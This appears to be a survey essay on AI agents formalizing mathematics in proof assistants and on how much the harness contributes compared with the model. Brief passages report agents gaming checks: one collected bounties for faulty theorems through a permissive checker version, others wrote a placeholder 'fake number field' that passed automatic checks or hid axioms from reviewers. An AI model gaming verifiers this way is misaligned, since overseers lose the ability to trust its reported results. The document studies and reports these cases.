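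Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, Gauss went from filling 30 gaps to finishing the whole theorem, and nobody outside the company can say whether a better model, a better harness or a larger budget made the difference. Comparing the prime number theorem with sphere packing has the same problem. Between the two projects, people stopped adding lemmas during the run, but the system, the theorem and the quality of the initial plan also changed.

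### Axiom's library on gaps between primes

Axiom Math, another start-up, has formalized a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Yitang Zhang first proved in 2013 that some finite bound exists, James Maynard later reduced it to 600, and Polymath, a large online collaboration, reached 246. The proof uses a sieve, a way of weighting whole numbers so that those with few small factors stand out. Mathlib lacked the type of sieve the proof needed, as Morrison notes in *Bounded gaps between primes*, an entry in a problem list on Lean's website.

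In *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe how they planned the proof themselves, breaking the argument into a blueprint that precisely states every definition and lemma and lists the earlier results each one uses. The company's system, AxiomProver, then produced the Lean proofs, drawing on Mathlib and on the volunteers' prime number theorem project. The team then reviewed the code and used other in-house tools to organize it into a library, PrimeGapsLib.

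That last stage deals with the problem the sphere-packing team faced. The library could soon be useful, because 246 is no longer the best bound. *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes* (Charton, Hong and colleagues, Axiom draft, 3 September 2026) reduces it to 212 with a sieve built on Maynard's and Polymath's. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists a proof of 186 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Lean checks of both new bounds assume some of the analytic estimates, and a library that already contains the basic sieve should make it easier to fill in what is missing.

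Axiom's page credits 42 people, eight of them as mathematical contributors, including Hariharan and his sphere-packing colleague Bhavik Mehta. The page does not report how long the work took, who wrote the Lean versions of the statements, or how often someone had to revise the blueprint because AxiomProver was stuck. The human share could therefore be anything from one good plan at the start to constant repair, as in the strong prime number theorem project.

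AxiomProver can also work without such a plan. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers usually give it a problem in ordinary language, which it translates into Lean and proves. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that AxiomProver had sometimes solved an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours. Axiom may have written a blueprint for the prime-gaps proof because the argument was too long for the system to organize by itself, or because the company wanted a tidy library. A run without the blueprint would settle this, but Axiom has not described one.

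### The fundamental theorem of matrix-product states

The people behind a project in quantum physics left the decomposition to agents and reviewed what the agents were trying to prove. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, formalized a theorem about matrix-product states, which are compact descriptions of a chain of N quantum particles. A list of matrices A¹, A², … determines the state. The coefficient for a sequence of particle values i₁, …, i_N is the trace of the product of the matching matrices. The theorem says that two lists A and B in a certain standard form give the same coefficients for every N exactly when a single invertible matrix X satisfies

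Bⁱ = X Aⁱ X⁻¹ for every i

One direction is easy because, in a product of the B matrices, each X⁻¹ cancels the X that follows it, and the X and X⁻¹ left at the ends don't change the trace. The other direction required a large new library.

The agents began with only the name of the theorem. They proved a special case with an unusual, purely algebraic argument, which suited what Mathlib already contained. A review article didn't give them enough detail for the full theorem, so the team supplied the original papers, and the agents produced a new strategy from those. An orchestrating agent then split the work among agents that searched the library, wrote proofs, simplified them and kept a blueprint up to date. The human supervisor added a new type of agent whenever a bottleneck kept recurring.

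The supervisor never wrote Lean or chose proof tactics. Instead, the team reviewed the blueprint six times, with help from separate reviewing agents, and found 10 to 30 problems each time. The most disruptive were unintended assumptions on which the agents had already built many lemmas. For example, one can rescale the matrices so that a certain operator leaves the identity matrix unchanged, or so that it preserves traces, but usually not both. The agents assumed both and correctly proved a theorem that covered far fewer cases than the intended one. After a person pointed this out, the agents reorganized the proof themselves.

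In another case, the agents used a definition that compared the states as the chain became infinitely long, although the theorem concerns every finite length. They could not repair the resulting proof and found the right approach only after the team reminded them that the definition was at fault. Faulty definitions had similarly stalled the agents in the textbook project.

The core of the project has about 62,000 lines and 2,300 declarations. Lu and colleagues estimate its model costs at $5,548, or about $2.40 per declaration, compared with about $17 for RepoProver. Declarations in the two projects are similar in length, so early human correction may have prevented a lot of wasted work. But the harness assigned cheaper models to simple jobs, and the team switched to newer models as they came out, which may also have lowered the cost. The estimate covers only interactive agent sessions and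 excludes the time of expert reviewers such as Cirac, who co-wrote the original papers on the theorem.

Lu and colleagues argue that this kind of supervision grows with the number of new definitions a person has to understand, not with the length of the proofs, since Lean checks those. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs almost no new definitions, but the theorem on matrix-product states depends on many that Mathlib lacked, and an error in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

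## Small teams and single agents with ordinary tools

RepoProver, AutoformBot and Prove2Me organize agents with custom software. Other projects have formalized long texts with little more than a coding agent on an ordinary subscription. They help fill in the part of the two-by-two table for a strong model in a simple harness, which the large runs leave empty.

### One agent and one repeated prompt

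*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how a single coding agent formalized much of James Munkres's standard textbook *Topology*. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2, wrote about 130,000 lines between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, on top of about 30,000 from the month before. It ran on a $200-a-month plan, so the two weeks cost about $100.

Urban used Megalodon, a little-known proof checker based on set theory, instead of Lean. In Chow's *Autoformalization using Megalodon* (2026), a public chat thread, Math, Inc.'s Poiroux said that OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't train their models specifically on Megalodon. If so, the agent can't have relied much on memorized Megalodon proofs, though it may have learned from proofs of the same theorems in better-known systems.

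The harness was very small. A script checked the agent's terminal once a minute. If nothing had changed, it sent the same short prompt, which told the agent to read a file of rules and work for as long as possible. Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times over the two weeks.

The rules file provided basic forms of the memory and scheduling found in a larger harness. By its 14th version, it required the agent to save numbered backups, summarize every change, keep a status line for each of the book's 39 sections and put major theorems ahead of exercises. It also forbade reverting to old versions, because the agent had once thrown away 9,000 lines that way. Urban later added a basic dependency graph through a script that listed, for each theorem, whether the agent had proved it and everything it depended on. Codex supplied its own tools for editing files and compressing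 long conversations.

Urban occasionally told the agent what to work on, including the Tietze extension theorem, under which a continuous real function on a closed subset of a suitable space extends to the whole space. Munkres's proof sums an infinite series of functions, but the book doesn't cover the necessary facts about convergence until eight sections later. The agent at first tried to follow its rules about order and wrote out the terms of the series one at a time, up to the twelfth. This took almost four hours and expanded the proof from 865 lines to 5,408. The agent then moved the later material forward and finished the proof, which came to 10,369 lines. It recovered on its own, though a human supervisor would probably have spotted the problem sooner.

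The January code still had gaps, which Megalodon marks with `admit`, as Lean does with `sorry`. Urban's list of complete proofs longer than 300 lines includes Tietze's theorem but not Tychonoff's, a central result about products of compact spaces. *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban) reports that the project had more than 350,000 lines by 18 February and was still unfinished. *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that the agent finished general topology after a few months.

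Some statements were also weaker than their names suggested. Urban asked ChatGPT to assess 30 major results, and it praised the "nontrivial induction" in `finite_product_compact`. Munkres's theorem covers any finite number of compact spaces, but the formal statement covers only two, so its proof needs no induction.

### The same book in Isabelle

*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same book and the same prompting loop. Isabelle is a mature proof assistant with a large library and a tool called Sledgehammer, which passes a goal to automatic provers and turns their answer into an Isabelle proof. The agents learned to outline a proof with a placeholder at every step and let Sledgehammer fill in as many as it could. In 24 working days they produced 85,472 lines with no placeholders left.

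GPT-5.2 wrote the first three of the formalized chapters, and Claude Opus 4.6 proved most of the rest. Those first chapters used the same model, book and loop as Urban's project, so the main difference was the proof assistant. The proof of Tietze's theorem took 324 lines in Isabelle, compared with 10,369 in Urban's project. Much of that difference comes from moving work into separate lemmas, since the whole Isabelle section has 3,597 lines. But Bryant and colleagues also credit Isabelle's library and Sledgehammer, and that explanation is plausible. Ordinary proof software can evidently do some of the work that the model would otherwise have to do.

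The Isabelle work needed more supervision, however, because Isabelle's automatic tools can run for minutes without producing a result. People wrote 129 of the 764 messages to Claude, including 59 corrections. For example, they told it to stop starting uncontrolled searches or "looking for low hanging fruit". A manual review later found weak definitions and several incomplete statements, including the same two-space version of the theorem on compact products.

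### Four agents competing for bounties

In February 2026, Brown and colleagues had four agents work on the second half of Munkres's book, which covers algebraic topology. Two ran on Codex 5.3, one on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents shared one repository and competed for bounties in simulated dollars, with no assigned roles.

Before the competition, one agent spent about eight hours writing 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements and estimating the difficulty of each theorem. Those estimates set the bounties. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying a tenth of its bounty, and could offer other agents bounties for lemmas it needed. Before saving their work, agents had to run a script to check that nobody had changed an existing definition or statement.

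The code grew from 19,000 to 121,000 lines in 63 hours, or about 39,000 lines a day, for about $150 in subscriptions. Brown and colleagues compare this with 7,000 lines a day for Urban's single agent over 60 days, a more than fivefold difference. The gain in speed came mostly from having four agents, since each wrote roughly as much per day as Urban's agent did during its two-week stretch, about 9,300 lines. Sharing a repository doesn't seem to have slowed them much.

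The agents reused each other's work. They collected 393 tokens in bounties for new lemmas, including 114 tokens from bounties posted by other agents. Another 312 tokens in bounties went unclaimed. Agents also reused lemmas that carried no bounty. For example, an agent called Alice used 11 small lemmas written by another agent, Bob, to prove that the fundamental group of a space is a group.

They also duplicated work. Bob had almost finished a 3,716-line proof but couldn't reserve the theorem because it already held ten reservations, the maximum. Alice replaced the whole proof with its own and took the bounty. Brown and colleagues don't measure how much effort the agents wasted this way. Competition also gave agents a reason to cheat, or at least rewarded mistakes. Charlie collected bounties for faulty theorems by using an older, more permissive version of Megalodon, until the researchers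 noticed and reset Charlie's balance.

The project remained far from complete. The agents never proved that the fundamental group of a circle is the group of integers, and their proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem depends on that result. The likely obstacle was a definition of sine and cosine so loose that the constant functions 0 and 1 satisfy it. The rule against editing definitions prevented agents from cheating, but it also preserved this mistake. They could have added a better definition under a new name, as an agent on Prove2Me did after another agent disproved its lemma, but none did.

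No run used the same four agents without bounties, so we can't tell whether the market helped. Simple instructions to cooperate might have worked just as well, with less stealing of proofs.

### Four missions beside a $100,000 textbook

Small groups completed several projects, called missions, on Prove2Me between mid-June and the end of July 2026. Chen and colleagues list four of them beside RepoProver's combinatorics textbook:

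| Project | Lines | Agents | Models | Days | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 9 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (lecture notes) | 55,000 | 3 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | $400 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | $200 |
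| Algebraic combinatorics (textbook, RepoProver) | 130,000 | 30,000 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | $100,000 |

On these figures, *Bandit Algorithms* was slightly longer than the combinatorics project and cost 1/250 as much. Chen and colleagues warn that the costs are not comparable. They count $200 per participant for the missions, roughly the price of a monthly subscription, whereas RepoProver's $100,000 is an estimate at metered prices.

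The two topology projects give an idea of how much this matters. Bryant and colleagues paid about $160 for their use of Claude, which would have cost $8,895 at list prices. Urban ran a tool that estimated the metered cost every hour, and its readings rose by about $890 in three days. At that rate, the two weeks that cost $100 by subscription would have cost about $4,000 at metered prices. So a dollar of subscription bought roughly $40 to $56 of metered use. If the same was true of *Bandit Algorithms*, its metered cost would be $16,000 to $22,000, and RepoProver's textbook would have cost about five times as much, rather than 250 times. This correction is rough because nobody has reported how fully the contributors used their plans.

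The agent counts are also hard to compare. RepoProver's 30,000 agents are separate runs, most of them short, whereas an agent on Prove2Me can keep working for days. Urban's project had one agent, but it would have had more than a thousand if each new prompt counted as a separate run.

The missions still look cheaper after these corrections. But Chen and colleagues warn that no row of the table can separate the effect of newer models from that of the Prove2Me harness. The books and papers also differ in difficulty, and the contributors worked in different ways.

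The topology projects suggest that a large, cheap formalization needs neither Prove2Me nor models as new as those in the missions. Urban's agent had no Prove2Me and ran on a model about as old as RepoProver's, yet it wrote the same number of lines in twice the time, though it left gaps that the missions did not. The Isabelle project also had no Prove2Me and used models older than any in the four missions, but it closed all its gaps by early April. Its subject may have been easier, because the agents could draw on one of the best-developed libraries in formal mathematics.

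Prove2Me might still have made the missions faster or made it easier for several people to combine their agents. The agents that proved Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, worked together entirely through the platform and finished in three days. Anthropic researchers used three Claude Max plans at $200 a month each, so three days cost about $60. The result is more impressive than the price suggests, because the proof uses the circle method, a substantial piece of analytic number theory. But Anthropic doesn't report a run without Prove2Me, how much the researchers guided the agents, or which model they used.

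### What practitioners say has changed

People who formalize mathematics with coding agents report that the agents' need for help has fallen rapidly. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from the software verification company Galois, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager" for the formalization as a whole. In Urban's project, a few lines of script and a rules file did much of the project manager's work.

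In February 2026, Taylor and a colleague set out to formalize their own papers. The work was "far from trivial" and the resulting code was very poor, but they had two papers in Lean within a month. In Buran's *Autoformalization at scale* (2026), a chat thread from the same month, Michael Rothgang said the technology was decent at proving theorems but its proofs were still much longer. By May, a programming-languages student with little experience of proof assistants was using Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize a paper. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), the student credits a single Claude Max subscription with making the task possible.

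Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor say most clearly that special tooling is now "largely unnecessary", in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (20 November 2026). In February and March, they had to design or call on special workflows, skills (files of instructions for a particular kind of task) and MCP, a protocol that connects agents to outside tools. Their guide offers a basic set of prompts for any paper of less than 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib and its own arguments.

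The claim applies only to one-off checks that a theorem is correct, where ugly code is acceptable, and it assumes a frontier model. Liehr and colleagues still include skills that improve the basic workflow, tips for longer papers and advice for building a reusable library. Formalizing a self-contained 150-page paper is also a far smaller job than formalizing the Fermat proof.

### A better model or a better coding agent?

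The special workflows may have become unnecessary because the models improved, or because coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do by default what users once had to set up. In the second case, the harness would matter as much as before, but the coding agents' developers would build it instead of the users.

If the model is responsible, a November model should do well in February's version of the coding agent, and if the coding agent is responsible, a February model should do well in November's version. None of these practitioners describes trying either combination, so the evidence is indirect.

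Some of the evidence suggests that the model deserves the credit. A user of Cursor and Codex wrote in Chow's thread that the agents became dramatically better at competition problems only with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, they had been "lazy" and often needed help. Cursor and Codex may also have changed over those months, but gradual changes to the software would not easily explain a sharp improvement with one model. Urban's project also suggests that the model deserves the credit, since OpenAI is unlikely to have built Megalodon tools into Codex.

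Codex could still have helped with general tasks such as managing long sessions, but it had clear limits there. Twice the session file grew so large that Codex could not continue, and Urban had to replace the file with a much earlier copy. A coding agent that handled long sessions better would have saved him some of this work, even with the same model.

Adding to a harness doesn't always help. Kaliszyk reports that a "Lessons Learned" file had not helped so far, while Urban thought a list of dependencies helped the agent orient itself. Both are impressions from projects without a control.

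I think short papers no longer need special workflows mainly because of the better model, with some help from the coding agents. Training models inside these products makes the two effects harder to separate. The users also got better. Liehr and colleagues write that working out the early methods taught them a great deal, and they had nine months of trial and error behind them when they wrote the guide. A beginner with the same model might find the old workflows more useful than they do.

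Testimony like this also leaves out most failures. Taylor reports that more than a dozen colleagues have verified their papers, but not how many tried. Chen and colleagues chose four completed missions and don't say how many others were started and abandoned. Someone whose agent produced nothing useful after a month has little reason to write a guide or a blog post. These accounts establish that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can complete projects of this size, but not how likely a newcomer is to do so.

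## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

Users' accounts can't show whether better results came from a better model or a better coding agent. Four studies from 2026 came closer to showing this by trying to change only the harness. Their tasks, from smallest to largest, were single open problems, bounds that depend on a chain of lemmas, a short textbook and whole research papers.

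### A basic loop on open problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. An open-source collection already had Lean statements for 353 of them. The strongest agent settled nine, for a few hundred dollars each. One was problem 125, which concerns sums a + b where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. The question was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N as N grows. The agent proved that they do not.

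In these experiments, the agent searches for one proof at a time. It receives a finished statement, uses what Mathlib already contains, and stops when a single file compiles. It doesn't have to build a library, agree on definitions with other agents or merge their code.

The team then compared the strongest agent with three simpler ones on the nine problems it had solved. In all four, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the proofs:

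- The basic agent edits a Lean file, compiles it after every edit and reads the errors. If a session ends without a proof, the agent writes what it has learned into the file as comments, and a new session starts from that file.
- The AlphaProof version can also pass unproved steps to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized prover.
- The evolutionary version keeps a shared database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks them seven at a time, and the provers mostly continue from those with high rankings.
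- The full agent has both AlphaProof and the database.

The basic agent and the AlphaProof version each made 100 separate attempts per problem, and the team sorted these attempts into ten groups of ten. A group succeeded if any of its attempts did. The other two each made ten runs per problem, with ten provers working together in each run. The table shows the share of groups or runs that produced a proof.

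| Erdős problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | With evolution | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 26, 741(i), 741(ii), 846 | 100% | 100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |

The basic agent found a proof of every problem, so none of the nine required the full agent's extra components. On problem 125, though, only one of the basic agent's ten groups succeeded, while the full agent succeeded in half its tries. But on problem 152, the basic agent succeeded in eight groups out of ten and the full agent in only one try out of ten. Evolution without AlphaProof did worse than the basic agent on seven of the nine problems and matched it on the other two.

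To compare costs, Tsoukalas and colleagues plotted the success rate against the average cost of a success, with one, three, six or ten basic attempts in a group. The curves rise and then flatten, because larger groups succeed more often but each further gain costs more. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent's proofs were two to five times cheaper than the basic agent's. On the others it was about half as cost-efficient. (The full agent's costs leave out AlphaProof's computing, about $60 per problem, which would not change the ranking.)

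These averages leave out the groups and tries that failed. On problem 125, a group of basic attempts would succeed one time in ten and the full agent one time in two, so the full agent's real advantage there is probably larger than the curves show. On problem 152, counting the failures favors the basic agent.

The team selected the nine problems because the full agent had solved them, and did not run the basic agent on the other 344. The full agent solves problem 152 only one time in ten, so it probably missed other problems of similar difficulty, and the basic agent might have solved some of those. The experiment therefore shows that the basic agent could repeat these successes, but not which harness would solve more problems in a fresh search.

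Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute the basic agent's later success to better models and to feedback from Lean, and expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink. That would mean the harness adds less as models improve, but the evidence is incomplete. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems with two smaller Gemini models, but the team reports no runs of the full agent with those models.

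*OEIS Open* (2026) reports a similar result. The full DeepMind agent had also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A simpler agent, with a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget, resolved 147 of the same 492 at no more than $50 each. But it ran on different models, so the simpler harness may account for little of the improvement.

### Feedback, tools and a human plan

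In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026), agents tightened known bounds on two mathematical constants by improving lemmas inside an existing proof. Partial progress counts in this task, whereas a search for a proof either succeeds or fails.

They illustrate the method with π. A regular polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides inside a circle of radius 1 has half-perimeter Pₙ, which is slightly less than π. Suppose one lemma states that sin x > x − x³/c for some constant c, and another that π < 4. Together they give

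π − Pₙ < (4/c)/4ⁿ

With c = 4, the factor 4/c is 1. If an agent proves the sharper lemma with c = 6, the factor drops to 2/3 and nothing else in the proof has to change. The real proofs work the same way but have many more lemmas.

People first arranged each proof as a blueprint and decided which lemmas the agents could improve. The formalization is partial. Lean checks how the lemmas combine, some background facts remain assumptions, and a separate program, Arb, checks numerical estimates that would take too long to check in Lean. The full system has three agents: a planner that picks a lemma to improve, a generator that edits and compiles the Lean code, and an evaluator that checks the result.

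The experiment compared this system with three reduced versions on problems involving two constants, all using Claude Opus 5 to write the mathematics. For Grothendieck's constant, which measures how far a standard shortcut can be from the true answer to a hard optimization problem, the agents tried to lower an error term, C, in a key lemma. For Korenblum's constant, from complex analysis, they tried to raise a lower bound.

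| Version | Grothendieck: C (lower is better) | Korenblum: bound (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.35646 |
| Full system | 0.0000025 | 0.35658 |
| Basic loop: one model call without tools, then a build and its error messages | 0.004 | 0.35648 |
| One-shot samples without feedback | 0.071 | No improvement |
| Full system without the partial formalization | No improvement | No improvement |

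The budgets were fair because each reduced version ran until it had used at least as much time and as many output tokens as the full system, and only iterations that began within the token budget counted. On Korenblum's constant, the basic loop also got three times the budget and still fell short, at 0.35653.

The records of the runs help explain the differences on Grothendieck's constant. Six one-shot samples produced four valid improvements, all based on the same idea. The basic loop went further and found the same main structural change as the full system. But its first version failed to build because of a style rule, and each failed build required another model call of 15 to 45 minutes. The full system could compile and repair its code within a session. It completed the same change and then added another, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1,600.

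This basic loop is weaker than DeepMind's basic agent, which can also compile after every edit, so the two studies don't conflict. A strong model that can run Lean as it works seems to get most of the benefit of feedback, while a model that has to wait for the result of each build gets much less.

Without the partial formalization, the agent did not improve the bound on either constant. For Korenblum's constant, it wrote 5,646 lines of Lean with no `sorry`, and the evaluator accepted all of them. But this code only rebuilt the theory behind the published proof, so its length did not reflect progress on the bound. The agent did not try to improve the bound until its ninth iteration, after it had used three times the normal budget.

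The missing component was mostly human preparation, so this result is better evidence about the value of a plan than about software. The task was also harder, because this version started from the published bound while the others started from a checkpoint that earlier runs had improved. Still, an agent with the full harness spent its whole budget recreating a structure that people had given to the other agents. This is some evidence that the sphere-packing blueprint may have saved Gauss a lot of work.

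A fixed plan can also hold agents back. Agents that are only allowed to sharpen the lemmas of an existing proof can't find a result that depends on a different method. In their main run, Li's team raised the bound on Korenblum's constant from 0.3554 to 0.356565. The mathematician Frank Wikström then used a different method to reach 0.4263, a gain about 60 times as large.

Each version ran only once on each constant, and the full system's results vary greatly from run to run. In a separate test, Li and colleagues restarted it five times from a much worse value of C, and the runs lowered C by factors between about 50,000 and 30 billion. The full system's lead over the basic loop, a factor of 1,600, is small compared with that spread. The restarts give only a rough idea of the variation, because they had more room for easy improvements and ran for different lengths of time. The full system won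 on both constants, which is some evidence that it is better, but the size of its lead might well change if the experiment were repeated.

The main run also showed how much the results depend on the checker. The evaluator had accepted values of C as low as 1/268,000 before the team found that some numerical routines cut their calculations short and were not rigorous. With rigorous routines, the best value was 2/7. Lean had not detected the problem because it took the numerical estimates as axioms. The team corrected this before the comparison in the table.

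### Removing parts of a textbook harness

*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* reports how the AutoformBot team tested a harness for formalizing Richard Stanley's notes on algebraic combinatorics, which contain 39 target statements. The team removed one of three feedback components at a time. Every version used Claude Opus 4.6, three workers per task, and a budget of 600 million price-weighted tokens.

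| Version | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77% |
| No replanning by the orchestrator, only a fixed task graph | 64% |
| No trace analyzer, so no guides from failed attempts | 57% |
| No supervisor, so no grading after each merge | 51% |

The version with a fixed task graph was the most efficient for about the first 100 million tokens. Replanning uses tokens and helps little while the original plan still works. Later, the fixed-graph version got stuck on the difficult targets, and its progress levelled off.

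Across the team's experiments, trace analyzers used on average about 1% of the compute, compared with 76% for workers. But workers used up the budget fastest when they didn't have the analyzers' guides.

Removing the supervisor lowered the score the most, by 26 points, but this result is harder to interpret. The supervisor grades new code with the same software that determines the final score, including three language-model judges, so only the full system could use the final test to correct its work. Some of the difference may reflect better knowledge of the judges' standards rather than better mathematics.

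The sample is also small, so a difference of 13 points is about five statements. If the targets were independent, luck could easily produce a gap that large between two runs, though a gap of 26 points would be unusual. But the targets depend on each other, so one early success or failure can affect several later ones. The team gives no figures for repeated runs.

A separate test varied the number of workers that race on each task. After four hours, runs with three or five workers had completed about 62% to 68% of the targets, compared with 44% for a run with one worker. At low budgets, the larger groups also completed more targets for the same number of tokens, even though the system discards every attempt but one. The team suggests that a lone worker wastes tokens on long, unsuccessful explorations, which a faster worker would cut short by finishing first.

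The token budget limits what these figures can show. The full system had completed 77% of the targets after 600 million tokens, but AutoformBot's final formalization of the notes reached 95% after about 1.4 billion. A version without guides might also have reached that level with more tokens. Only the version with a fixed task graph clearly levelled off.

### A shared record for whole research papers

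Zhang and colleagues built LeanMarathon for research papers. A single Lean file is its blueprint and the only record of the mathematics that its agents share. Each lemma has a Lean statement, the same statement in ordinary language and an informal proof. An unproved lemma can also list the earlier lemmas its proof should use.

Before a change enters the main version, software checks that the informal proof cites exactly the lemmas that the Lean proof uses, so the two versions of the plan can't diverge. It also rejects any lemma that nothing later depends on. Agents tend to leave such lemmas behind when they stop working toward the theorem.

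Four kinds of agent have narrow jobs:

- The blueprinter reads the paper and writes all the statements, with a placeholder for every proof. It tries to divide the argument so that a mistake in one statement would affect few others.
- The target reviewer checks the main theorems but can't edit them.
- A worker proves one lemma. It looks for errors and counterexamples before it starts, and it may add helper lemmas just before its own. The editing tool prevents it from changing the Lean statement or any other part of the file.
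- The refiner repairs faulty statements and consults the paper to do so. If a finished proof no longer compiles after a repair, the refiner must replace the whole proof with a placeholder, and a worker starts again.

Because workers edit separate parts of the file, the harness merged 135 of their changes, up to 16 from a single round, without a conflict. RepoProver's agents, which could edit any file, often interfered with each other's work.

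LeanMarathon, running GPT-5.5 in Codex without web access, formalized all seven target theorems in two papers on Erdős problems. The three runs proved 258 lemmas and theorems and would have cost about $1,070 at list prices. Much of the work was in steps that the papers don't spell out. One "routine calculation" took about 14 lemmas, and a step justified only by "an induction gives" took 22. A worker also found an unjustified step in the published proof of one theorem, and the refiner repaired it.

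The comparison between harnesses came from an earlier failure. A previous version of LeanMarathon had worked on the paper about a problem of Erdős and Graham for about twelve days without finishing:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Could the refiner read the paper? | No | Yes |
| When could a worker give up? | Also when it expected a proof to exceed a fixed number of lines | Only with a specific fault in the statement or input |
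| Time | About 12 days | About 3 days |
| Problems reported by agents | 137 | 16 |
| Final code | 12,910 lines, 26 uses of `sorry` | 8,513 lines, no `sorry` |
| Main theorems proved | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The earlier refiner saw only the blueprint. When a worker got stuck, the refiner could not check whether the blueprint had departed from the paper or the paper itself had a gap, so it invented new theory, each time moving the blueprint further from the paper's argument. People then ran two repair passes that had access to the paper, but by then the blueprint could not be repaired.

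Zhang and colleagues conclude that both changes were necessary, but their experiment can't support this because they never tested either change alone. Access to the paper looks more important, since only 14 of the 137 reported problems mentioned the line limit. At some point the team replaced an unlimited time allowance for Lean's proof search with a fixed one. This may have contributed too, since the first improvement they credit to the fixed allowance comes from the later run. Their comparison also omits the earlier run's model and token use.

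The team redesigned the harness after it failed on this paper and then tested the new version on the same paper, which favors the redesign. The other paper is a fairer test of the new design, but the team never ran the earlier version on it.

The comparison with Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, is weaker evidence about harnesses. Aristotle received the same papers and target statements. On the Erdős–Graham paper, it worked for 40 hours and produced 751 lines but left the two hardest results unproved. On the other paper, it spent 24 hours on one theorem and returned a 24-line file without a proof. Aristotle has its own models as well as its own harness, so either could be responsible for these failures.

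An ordinary Codex session with GPT-5.5 would be a better baseline. It might do quite well, since the mathematician Boris Alexeev had already used Codex to formalize one of the seven theorems. Five runs of LeanMarathon on the Erdős–Graham paper and five of plain Codex with the same budget would cost about $2,600.

LeanMarathon failed on a third paper, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The proof relies on advanced algebraic number theory that Mathlib lacks, and the harness doesn't allow agents to assume missing results as axioms. The agents instead defined a fake number field, a record with placeholder values. The code compiled and passed every automatic check, but later steps needed the properties of an actual number field, so the run stalled.

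Zhang and colleagues conclude that a harness can organize work but can't supply a large missing theory. That may be too general, because agents with a different model and harness built a lot of missing theory in the Fermat run two months later. The failure Zhang and colleagues report shows that a strict rule against axioms can lead agents to write empty definitions, much as AutoformBot's stricter reviews led agents to hide axioms more subtly.

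### Which parts helped more than once

Of the harness features tested, feedback from a checker has the most consistent evidence of helping. With the same model, one-shot samples reduced the error term for Grothendieck's constant 14-fold, while the basic loop reduced it 250-fold. The basic agent in the DeepMind study needed little more than this kind of feedback to repeat all nine successes. AutoformBot's supervisor is also a checker, but it checks statements as well as proofs.

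Memory also helped when the agents recorded lessons rather than just failed code. AutoformBot's guides and the comments of DeepMind's basic agent both contain such lessons. This may be why these agents avoided a problem Li and Li found in a smaller model, which tended to copy its own failed proof. In *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service that runs on an open-weight model, restarting from saved work raised the share of problems proved from 83.4% to 94.2%. On 24 olympiad problems, the number solved rose from 5 to 22. The restarts also used more compute, so the whole gain can't be attributed to memory.

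The evidence that decomposition helps is stronger when a human does it. In the study of constants, there was no progress without a human blueprint. When the model has to split the theorem itself, the gain can be modest. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested several workflows with GPT-5.5 on 398 problems in theoretical computer science. Splitting each theorem once at the start raised the success rate of a single run from 15.1% to 18.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in five runs from 21.1% to 23.4%. Finding a useful way to split a proof is a large part of the mathematics, so a model that can't work out how to prove a theorem may not be able to divide it usefully either.

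Elaborate search has the weakest record. Evolution alone made DeepMind's agent perform worse, and the full agent with only one prover did worse than the basic agent. In a less carefully matched test, Li's team tried an evolutionary program on Korenblum's constant. None of the 103 versions the program evaluated improved the published bound.

| Study | Model | Task | Budget | Runs of each version | Effect of the harness |
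|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 Erdős problems | Unequal, compared by cost | 100 basic attempts or 10 full tries per problem | Same problems solved, at different rates and costs |
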